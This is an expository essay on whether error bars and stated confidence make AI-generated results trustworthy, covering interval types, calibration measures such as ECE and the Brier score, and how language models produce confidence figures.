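# Error Bars and Stated Uncertainty as Grounds for Trusting AI-Generated Results

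## What an error bar on an AI result claims

An error bar is a range around a result that shows how far the result might lie from the truth, like the "plus or minus 3 points" beneath an opinion poll. AI systems now produce many of the results that carry error bars, such as survey estimates, forecasts and whole statistical analyses, and they often supply the error bars too. Sometimes they instead give a stated confidence, which is a probability, in numbers or words, that the system attaches to its own answer. Whether either is a reason to trust the result depends a good deal on how the system produced the error bar or confidence.

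An official in a city considering a road toll asks an AI system what share of commuters would accept it, and the system reports 55%, plus or minus 1 point. The whole range, from 54% to 56%, is above half, which seems to support telling the council that most commuters would accept the toll. But the official does not know whether the 1-point margin came from a statistical formula, a predictive model, or a language model's own judgment, because all three look the same on the screen.

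### Where the "plus or minus 1" could come from

Suppose first that the system ran code on a file of 10,000 yes-or-no answers, 5,500 of them yes. It applied the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a share, √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10,000), and got about 0.005, or half a percentage point. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% range, gives just under 1 point. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula uses only the share and the number of answers, so it gives the same result for any 10,000 answers that are 55% yes, wherever they came from.

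The official can believe it only if the answers come from a suitable sample of the city's commuters. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin applies only where every person had a known and non-zero chance of being in the sample. This rules out online polls that people opt into. The 10,000 answers might not come from people, because some vendors now sell answers from simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a person of a given description would. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, decline to call such a collection a sample because generating it is "not a sampling design".

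The formula also assumes that somebody chose the analysis before looking at the data. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, may not meet this assumption. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) explain in *Inference After Coding Agents* that such an agent can inspect the data, choose variables, estimate a few models and look at the results before it decides what to report. With the toll file, it might leave out people who rarely drive, or count "probably" as a yes. Both choices are defensible, but if the agent made them after seeing the answers, the usual guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of analysis depended on the same data used to calculate the error bar. This is true even if the agent wasn't trying to get a flattering number.

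A predictive model gets its 1 point in a quite different way, from a record of past misses. Say a developer has data on 200 earlier toll proposals in other cities, including the share of voters who backed each one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple recipe called split conformal prediction, which would go like this:

1. Fit the model on 100 of the cities.
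2. Let it predict the vote in the other 100, and record the size of each miss.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and, for a 95% range, take the 96th.
4. Put that distance on either side of the prediction for the new city.

If the 96th miss is 1 point, the system reports 55%, plus or minus 1. If the new city is of the same sort as the others, its miss is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 96 with probability 96/101, just over 95%. This holds even if the model is bad, because its large misses make the range wide.

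The new city does have to resemble the ones that supplied the misses. The exact condition, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that the cities could swap places in the list without changing the probabilities. A city that plans to charge by the mile, when all the others charged a flat fee, probably fails it. The 95% is also an average over cities, so the ranges could nearly always be right for small towns and often wrong for capitals. Missing by a point or less in 96 votes out of 100 would be a remarkably good record for a model of public opinion, so an official who learned that the number came from such a model should ask to see the misses.

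The system may also have calculated nothing. A language model asked for an estimate and a margin can write "plus or minus 1" the same way it writes any other text. In one set-up in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an AI agent reads another agent's code and conclusion, then estimates how many of 100 repeat analyses, each with slightly different reasonable decisions, would give a more positive answer. The agent must answer with a whole number from 0 to 100 and may not run any analysis of its own, so the number is expressed as a frequency but doesn't come from counting the results of repeat analyses.

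The model's range may still be worth something, as an experienced engineer's guess can be. But the official has no formula whose assumptions can be checked, so support for the range has to come from the model's record. Over many questions of this kind, its 95% ranges would need to contain the truth about 95% of the time. This agreement between stated uncertainty and the observed frequency of being right is called calibration, and establishing it requires measurement.

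### Five terms

"Error bar" can refer to any reported range, whatever method produced it. The terms underneath it are more exact, and they are easy to mix up:

- The *point estimate* is the single figure that the analysis puts forward, here 55%.
- The *standard error* measures how much that figure would typically vary from one random sample of 10,000 commuters to the next, here about half a point.
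- A *confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated uses, if its assumptions hold; for the toll, the 95% interval is 54% to 56%.
- A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true share of willing commuters with a stated probability, given the answers and a *prior*, which is a description of how likely each possible share seemed before the answers came in.
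- A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a single future or unseen value with a stated frequency, such as the yes share when the city votes on the toll next spring.

The prior can change a credible interval a lot. With a flat prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the toll data again give almost exactly 54% to 56%. An analyst who remembers how unpopular earlier tolls were might instead use a prior that carries the weight of 10,000 earlier answers, with only 40% in favour. The same data then give 47.5%, plus or minus 0.7, which is no longer a majority and has a narrower error bar. AAPOR's *Understanding a credibility interval* warns that these intervals depend explicitly on the assumptions of the chosen statistical model.

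A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an inferred quantity, such as the true share of willing commuters, while a prediction interval expresses uncertainty about a future observation (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Even an identical second survey of 10,000 commuters would have its own random variation. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) shows that under ideal conditions a 95% confidence interval contains the estimate from a second, equally precise study only 83% of the time. To capture the second survey's result 95% of the time, the official would need an interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points. A vote next spring is even harder to predict, because people can change their minds before then.

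As Haußmann and colleagues point out, one practical advantage of the prediction interval is that anyone can check it. Once the city votes, the result is either inside the range or outside it, whereas nobody can directly observe the true share of commuters who would accept a toll.

### What the 95% describes

The 95% in a confidence interval describes how often the procedure, over many uses, gives an interval that contains the true value. Most people would read the toll result as a 95% chance that the true share lies between 54% and 56%, but any one interval either contains the true value or does not. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who set out the theory in the 1930s, asked whether one could attach the probability to a particular interval after seeing the data. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his reply: "The answer is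 obviously in the negative".

They also give an example that shows why the distinction matters. In it, you draw two numbers at random from a population whose average you want to know. If the first is larger than the second, you report a range from minus infinity to infinity. Otherwise, you report an empty range. This procedure captures the average half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet nobody who sees one of its ranges should be 50% sure that it contains the average, because the infinite range certainly does and the empty one certainly doesn't.

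A narrow interval doesn't necessarily mean precise knowledge either. In another of their examples, two researchers split 50 participants at random and analyse 25 each. One gets 52 plus or minus 2, and the other gets 53 plus or minus 4. The first estimate is no better than the second, because both rest on the same amount of data, so the right way to combine them is to take the plain average, 52.5.

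This matters little for the toll. With 10,000 yes-or-no answers, the width hardly varies from sample to sample, and the flat-prior credible interval is practically the same range. An official who reads the 95% as a probability will therefore not be far wrong, provided the assumptions hold. The assumptions are the greater risk, and Greenland and colleagues stress how many there are. Anyone relying on the interval must assume that researchers identified the right people, reached them and got their cooperation, that those who dropped out do not differ in ways the analysis ignores, and that nobody picked the analysis for its result.

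Ashton (2026) points out in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* that when people ask an AI to run a named statistical method, the calculation can finish without errors and return a narrow interval, yet nothing in the output shows whether the data met the method's requirements. The nominal level is the share of cases that intervals are supposed to cover, such as 95%, while coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. An AI system can print any nominal level, but coverage depends on how well the method's requirements match the real data.

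### Errors that more data will not shrink

The formula behind the toll's 1 point measures sampling error, the error that comes from observing a limited number of cases. Sampling error shrinks as cases are added, but with diminishing returns. The margin is about 3 points for a random sample of 1,000 people, about 2 points for 2,000, and 1 point for roughly 10,000. With a million answers, it would be a tenth of a point.

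Systematic error pushes results the same way each time and does not shrink as cases are added. If the toll question mentioned shorter journeys but not the price, it would bias every answer towards yes, and adding answers would narrow the error bar around the wrong number. Ashton sketches a similar case in which an AI estimates the jump in test scores after a school reading programme began. The estimate has a proper confidence interval, but the state switched to a different reading test that same year, so the analysis measures the change of test.

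Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) note in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that unrepresentative samples and inaccurate answers may cause more uncertainty than sampling does, but are harder to quantify. They distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the figure itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, a tossed coin hidden under someone's hand has a 1 in 2 chance of being heads, but that figure doesn't reflect any doubt about whether the person who supplied the coin is a trickster. Communicators usually put indirect uncertainty in a list of caveats, if they mention it at all. For polls, AAPOR says that no measurable overall margin of error exists. Another AAPOR piece, *Building trust through more realistic expectations*, acknowledges that the margin pollsters do report is usually too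 small.

The three ways of getting to 1 point also treat systematic error differently. The formula leaves it out completely. A range built from past misses includes the systematic error the model made in those cases, because the developer compared its predictions with real votes, but it doesn't account for any new systematic error in the next city. Because a language model can read the questionnaire, its judgment could in principle allow for a leading question or a doubtful sample, but nothing guarantees that it will.

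Systematic error probably matters more for AI results than for traditional ones. Interviewing 10,000 commuters is expensive, so sampling error limits the precision of an ordinary survey. When a system can generate or label another 10,000 items for very little money, researchers can make sampling error almost as small as they want, and most of the remaining error is systematic.

### Trusting a result and acting on it

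Whether the official believes the error bar is a separate question from whether they act on the result. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the AI's result. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An official with a deadline tomorrow may put the 55% in the council paper despite having little faith in it, and another may find it convincing but never use it because the council has already voted.

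People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect AI advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly, which is more demanding than being generally favourable or sceptical towards AI.

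An error bar should help the official with this decision. If the estimate is 55%, plus or minus 1, the official can go ahead. If it is 55%, plus or minus 8, a majority may oppose the toll, and it would be sensible to pay for a better survey first. But the system may report 1 when it should have reported 8, or it may correctly report 8 and the official may read only the 55%. The usefulness of an error bar on an AI result therefore depends on whether it deserves belief and whether the people who read it respond to it as they should.

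## Measuring whether stated uncertainty is calibrated

A single answer cannot show whether a stated confidence of 90% was justified, because even a well-calibrated system is wrong about one time in ten at that confidence. Testing calibration requires many questions whose true answers the tester knows or will learn, along with the confidence the system stated for each one. Meteorologists developed many of the methods, since they can forecast a probability of rain every day and soon find out whether it rained.

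### Grouping answers by stated confidence

Suppose the official's AI system answers 100 factual questions about transport policy. It states 90% confidence for 60 answers and 60% for the other 40. The official's staff look up all 100 and find that 45 of the 60 answers stated at 90% are right (75%), as are 26 of the 40 stated at 60% (65%).

A *reliability diagram* plots these results, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share correct up the side. A perfectly calibrated system would put every point on the diagonal line where the two are equal. Points below the line indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here one point is 15 percentage points below the line and the other is 5 above it. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated the same comparison for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and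 the table suggested that the forecaster should adjust their scale. Brier added that one also needs to know how often the forecaster used each part of the scale. Forecasts near 0% or 100% are generally the most useful, so a forecaster who never makes any is not much help.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between stated confidence and share correct in each group, ignores its direction, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

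ECE = (60/100) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

On average, then, the stated confidence was 11 points away from the share correct. This system stated only two confidence values. If a system states many different values, such as 83%, 84% and 86%, there may be too few answers at each one to compare, so testers usually sort the answers into *bins*, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average stated confidence in each bin with the share correct.

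*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) groups confidence scores into ten bins of equal width, a common choice. It scores the model's confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, while other researchers score only the option the model picked. Two papers can therefore report quite different ECEs for the same model on the same questions.

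### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, take the stated confidence, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all answers, and lower is better. A right answer stated at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 60%, the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. For the transport questions this gives:

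(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.218

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Stating 50% every time would get 0.25, so 0.218 is not impressive. (Brier's original version added up the squares for both rain and no rain, which doubles everything, so a score of 0.4 in an old paper may correspond to 0.2 in a new one.)

Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three parts, which meteorologists call reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that you can get all three by scoring the same answers with different confidences attached:

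- With the confidences the system stated, 90% and 60%, the score is 0.2180.
- With each group relabelled to its actual share correct, 75% and 65%, it is 0.2035.
- With the overall share correct, 71%, attached to every answer, it is 0.2059.

Relabelling improves the score by 0.0145, which measures *miscalibration*. The relabelled version beats the flat 71% by 0.0024, which measures *discrimination*, or how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The third term, *base-rate uncertainty*, is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059 and depends only on the share of answers that were right. The original score is 0.0145 − 0.0024 + 0.2059 = 0.218.

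The split is useful because the parts need different fixes. Zhu and Ebert, in training material on forecast verification, note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A developer could make the transport system print 75% wherever it now prints 90%. That would remove most of the miscalibration in this batch, but the system's stated confidence would still separate good answers from bad ones poorly.

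Base-rate uncertainty also makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. A system that gets 95% of easy questions right can score 0.0475 by stating 95% every time, without distinguishing the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such comparisons can confuse how predictable the cases were with how good the forecaster was.

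### Why an ECE of zero can be useless

A system could give the same 100 answers but state 71% confidence in each. Its ECE would be zero, because 71 of the answers are right. But the official, who has time to check perhaps 40 answers, couldn't use the stated confidence to choose which ones. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) uses this kind of system to argue that calibration alone doesn't make stated probabilities useful.

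*RCProb* (2026) compares several methods for simplifying decision-tree models so that people can read them. The method with the lowest ECE had an average stated confidence of 72% and was right about 72% of the time, but its Brier score was much worse than the other methods' scores.

Calibration is not strictly necessary either. Suppose a third system also gets 71 answers right. It states 80% confidence for 60 answers, of which 57 (95%) are right, and 50% for the other 40, of which 14 (35%) are right. It is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, but its stated confidence still separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

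| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | Errors found by checking 40 answers, least confident first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.11 | 0.218 | 14 of 29 |
| Always 71% | 0 | 0.206 | about 12 of 29 |
| 80% or 50% | 0.15 | 0.142 | 26 of 29 |

The system with the worst ECE is easily the most useful for deciding what to check, and the Brier score ranks it first. The Brier score also ranks the always-71% system above the original one, because the original system's overconfidence worsens its score more than its slight discrimination improves it.

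Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a system is. They would use them only during development, to check whether a system needs correcting, and they see no practical use for them if nobody can change the system. I think that last claim is too strong for someone in the official's position. Someone who can't change the system can still learn from a reliability diagram that claims it made with 90% confidence were correct about 75% of the time, and lower their confidence in its claims to match. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, recommends choosing systems by measures such as the Brier score and also looking at calibration plots, which seems right.

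### Proper scoring rules

In 1950, Brier worried that forecasters who knew the scoring method might be tempted to state something other than what they believed, which he called "playing the system". A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the algebra is short. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the system states p, the expected cost is

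q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system can't change q(1 − q), so it does best by making p equal to q. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome matters because a model trained on the plain distance would learn to exaggerate its confidence. With the plain distance, a right answer stated at 90% would receive a penalty of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 if the model stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%.

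The logarithmic score, another widely used proper rule, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The penalty for being wrong at 100% confidence is therefore infinite, compared with 1 under the Brier score. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that proper rules can rank the same models differently because they weigh mistakes differently.

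ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The always-71% system shows that withholding information can leave ECE at its best possible value. A forecaster can also lower ECE by making forecasts they know to be false. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work, restated here with round numbers. A forecaster faces 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly won't happen, then 100 that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. If the coin lands heads 54 times, the honest forecaster is off by 4 percentage points on a third of the forecasts, which gives an ECE of about 0.013.

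A forecaster who notices the surplus of heads can offset it by stating 50% for eight of the events that certainly won't happen. Now 54 of the 108 events stated at 50% have come true, exactly half, so the ECE is zero. Under the Brier score, each of the eight false statements adds a penalty of 0.25, whereas an honest forecast of 0% would have added none.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proposes a measure that never favours misreporting, for tests where the system states all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a binned error with squared gaps can have the same property, as long as the outcomes don't influence the bins. But Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts come one at a time and the forecaster sees each outcome, no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated forecasts from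 miscalibrated ones can be perfectly truthful. Adding a small Brier-type term helps such a measure come very close.

### How bins distort ECE

Binning creates two further problems, which push ECE in opposite directions.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them. Suppose a bin runs from 80% to 100% and holds 50 answers stated at 82%, of which 49 are right, and 50 stated at 98%, of which 41 are right. The average confidence is 90%, and 90 of the 100 answers are right, so the bin adds nothing to ECE even though each group's stated confidence was 16 points away from its accuracy. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. They tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Its calibration error appeared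 to be about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Narrow bins make the measurement noisy because each holds few answers. If a bin holds a single answer stated at 90%, the gap is 10 points if the answer is right and 90 if it is wrong, so it can never be zero, however well calibrated the system is. With 13 answers in the bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 points. These chance errors don't cancel out, because ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew 200 cases at a time and sorted them into 15 bins. The measured ECE was consistently large.

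The way calibration error is estimated can change which system looks better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image classifiers of differing accuracy and found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) to choose among three correction methods for each of ten models. The choice matched the one based on a more careful estimate for only three of the ten models.

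ECE can also change sharply when the stated confidences barely change. If a system states 50% confidence in each of 100 answers and half are right, its ECE is zero. If it instead states 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, its ECE is almost 0.5 when the answers are grouped by stated value.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins as long as the share of correct answers keeps rising from each bin to the next. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a suggestion that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so that eight times as much data would justify twice as many bins. Testers who report an ECE should at least include the number of cases, the number of bins and how they drew the bins.

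Binning also affects the three-part split of the Brier score, but not the score itself. The parts add up exactly to the score only if every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found that with few bins the three parts could add up to as much as 25% more than the real score for a set of sea-temperature forecasts. Two extra terms for variation within the bins make up the difference.

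### Scoring intervals

The basic check for intervals is to compare their coverage with the nominal level. If a system gives 95% intervals for 200 toll votes and 190 of the results fall inside, its coverage is 95%, which matches the nominal level.

A system can achieve the right coverage with useless intervals. If it predicted that every yes share would fall between 0% and 100%, it would never miss. To get exactly 95% coverage, it could give that range for 19 votes out of 20 and an impossible one for the twentieth. So a test also has to measure *width*, the distance from the bottom of the interval to the top.

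The *interval score* combines the two. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many people call it the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside)

Here α is one minus the nominal level, so for a 95% interval α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. The second penalty is zero if the true value is inside the interval. Lower scores are better in this version, although Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work treats lower scores as better.

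Suppose one system gives intervals of plus or minus 1 point for 20 toll votes and misses four of them by 3 points each. Its average score is 2 + 40 × (4 × 3)/20 = 26. Another system gives plus or minus 5 points and misses one vote by 1 point, for an average score of 10 + 40 × 1/20 = 12. The wider intervals get the better (lower) score. The system that always gives 0% to 100% scores 100.

The factor of 2/α makes the score proper. Moving the top of a 95% interval up by a tiny amount adds that amount to the width every time, and cuts the penalty by 40 times as much whenever the true value lies above the top. This improves the expected score only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same goes for moving the bottom down, so the system does best by reporting an honest central 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance beyond each end.

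Gneiting and Raftery use a simulation to show why a tester needs more than coverage and average width. They generated a long series of numbers whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and tried three ways of making 95% intervals, with 100,000 intervals each. All three covered the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that widened when prediction got harder had an average width of 4.00 and a score of 9.55, where lower is better. Intervals with one fixed range had a width of 5.45 and a score of 16.09. The third method had the smallest average width, 3.79, but its score of 10.64 was worse than that of the widening intervals. It got its narrow average by shrinking the interval to a single point when prediction was hardest.

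A practical drawback of the interval score is that it is in the units of whatever the system is predicting. If a test mixes vote shares with city budgets in dollars, the budgets will dominate the overall score. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on rough-estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. It avoids this problem by scoring answers in powers of ten, so being off by a factor of ten counts the same on every question.

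### How many cases a test needs

Measured coverage has its own error bar. If a system's true coverage is 95% and the tester tries 100 independent intervals, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or 2.2 percentage points, so a result anywhere from about 91% to 99% would be consistent with that true coverage. A system whose true coverage is 90% would capture 93 or more of the 100 values about one time in five. With 500 questions, the number in Epstein and colleagues' test set, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

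Small tests can be nearly worthless. If a vendor published seven 95% intervals, all seven would contain the truth about 70% of the time if their true coverage were 95% (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and 21% of the time if it were only 80%. It would take 59 successes in a row to make a true coverage below 95% implausible by the usual 5% standard. Higher nominal levels need more cases, because 100 good 99% intervals should produce only one miss.

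If the transport answers stated at 90% were right 90% of the time, the standard error for 60 of them would be 3.9 points, so a shortfall of 15 points is almost certainly real overconfidence. The 5-point gap at 60% is well within chance for 40 answers. Assigning the two confidence levels at random would have produced an average discrimination term of about 0.0021, so the measured 0.0024 is hardly any evidence that the system's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, in general, a split calculated from a limited sample overstates what recalibration could achieve.

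All of these figures hold only if the cases are independent. A hundred intervals calculated from one biased survey may all miss together, which makes the test closer to a test of one case than of a hundred. The ranges built from past misses, described earlier, can fail in a similar way. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee for these ranges is an average over possible sets of past data, so an unusual set could leave a developer with ranges that miss nearly every future case.

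### When a good average hides a failure

Suppose the 200 toll votes came from 160 small towns and 40 large cities, and the intervals contained the result in 158 of the towns and 32 of the cities. Overall coverage is 190 out of 200, or 95%. But coverage is almost 99% in the towns and only 80% in the cities, so an official in a large city who relied on the average would expect one miss in twenty and get one in five. Averaging can also hide errors in stated confidence. If a system states 80% confidence for every answer, and is right 90% of the time about history and 70% of the time about law, its ECE over equal numbers of both is zero.

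*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a more extreme case. A doctor gives each patient a 95% range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they are right for everyone else.

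Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual patient. Barber and colleagues recount an earlier proof that a method with such a guarantee would generally have to give ranges of infinite average length. This is because outcomes might change abruptly at exactly this patient's combination of age, history and symptoms, and no finite set of other patients can rule that out.

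Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to meet it is to use 99.5% ranges for everybody. Then only 0.5% of patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same tenth of the population, the miss rate in that group is 5%. Those ranges will usually be very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better while guaranteeing 95% coverage in every possible group of that size.

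A tester can name a few groups in advance, such as large cities or patients under 25, and measure coverage in each. This takes a lot of data because each group contains only some of the cases. With 40 cities, the standard error at 95% coverage is 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for all 200 votes. The eight misses among the large cities are still far more than chance would normally produce, since good intervals would miss about two. But if the tester had searched through dozens of groupings after seeing the results, some group would probably have looked bad by chance, and the tester would need fresh cases to find out whether the failure was real.

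## How language models arrive at a stated confidence

When an AI system puts "90% confident" next to an answer, the language model may have calculated that probability while writing the answer, or estimated afterwards how likely the answer was to be true. It may also have written "90%" as ordinary text, or given the same answer in nine attempts out of ten. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, and they differ in how much computation they need and in how they go wrong.

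Suppose the official asks when Stockholm made its congestion charge permanent. The right answer is 2007, but the question is easy to get wrong because the city ran a trial in 2006.

### Reading the probability of the answer's tokens

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. If the model writes "2007" as "20" and then "07", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of 0.54.

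Long answers get low probabilities because more numbers are multiplied together. Researchers often correct for this by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, here the square root, which gives 0.73. So the same answer can have a confidence of 54% or 73%, depending on the convention.

The method takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But customers can use it only if the vendor returns those probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several of OpenAI's recent GPT models still return them.

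Token probabilities also depend on wording. If the model gives "2007" a probability of 40%, "In 2007" 30% and "August 2007" 20%, its total probability for the right year is 90%, but software that reads only the top answer will report 40%. This matters little for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but a lot for free text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that free text may have no single correct sequence of tokens to measure.

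A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has usually settled on an answer during the reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer are nearly certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this with a small reasoning model that got 63% of its questions right. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its answer-token probabilities was 0.36, which suggests an average confidence close to 99%. Even so, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, the best result of any method in that test. The probabilities were therefore useful for choosing which answers to check, but far too high to take literally.

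### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Software can instead show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". Researchers call this method P(True), and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit it to work from 2022. The method largely avoids the wording problem, because "2007" and "August 2007" lead to the same one-word verdict. It also works on answers from a person or another model.

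Asking the model whether its own answer is true takes a second, short request, and the customer still needs access to token probabilities. The main weakness is that the same training text shapes both the answer and the check. If that text links the Stockholm charge mostly to 2006, the model is likely to answer 2006 and then judge 2006 to be true. Because the model judges one answer at a time, it can also give 80% to 2006 and 70% to 2007.

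### Asking for a percentage or a phrase

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or by choosing from a list of phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to numbers in equal steps, so that "somewhat high" counted as 67%. The method adds only a few tokens to the answer and works with any model, even in an ordinary chat window.

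The percentage a model states as its confidence need not match its token probabilities. An inaccurate percentage may therefore mean either that the model has no internal signal that the answer is doubtful, or that it has one and expresses it badly. The percentage also changes with the phrasing of the request.

In research from 2023 and 2024, chat models' stated percentages were often better calibrated than their token probabilities, but they were still too high, and later work found that they clustered at a few round numbers. The usual advice for people who used models to grade text was to prefer token probabilities. Hsiao repeated the comparison on newer models and found that this advice no longer holds for them. In the test prompt, Hsiao warned the model that it had been consistently overconfident in the past, then asked it to argue that the answer was "true", argue that it was "false",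 and decide.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether text was faithful to its sources, for example, its calibration error fell from 8.9 percentage points to 3.8 with this prompt. On OpenAI's GPT-5 models, confidence stated under this prompt was also more reliable than token probabilities for more subjective judgments. Models from before 2025 became less accurate under the same prompt, so a prompt that helps one generation may harm another. Hsiao tested models only as judges of text, and the gains may not carry over to factual questions like the one about Stockholm.

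### Sampling several answers

Models usually generate tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If the official's system runs the Stockholm question ten times and gets 2007 seven times, 2006 twice and 2008 once, it can report 2007 with 70% confidence. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Comparing longer answers requires deciding which ones agree. *Semantic entropy*, a method from 2023, groups answers by meaning, so that "2007" and "the year after the trial" count as the same, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. The split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to 2.30 if they all have different meanings. A developer who wants a percentage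 must first check how often answers at each level of entropy turn out to be right, because entropy isn't a probability.

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, a serious drawback for a model that reasons at length before each answer. The more basic problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time.

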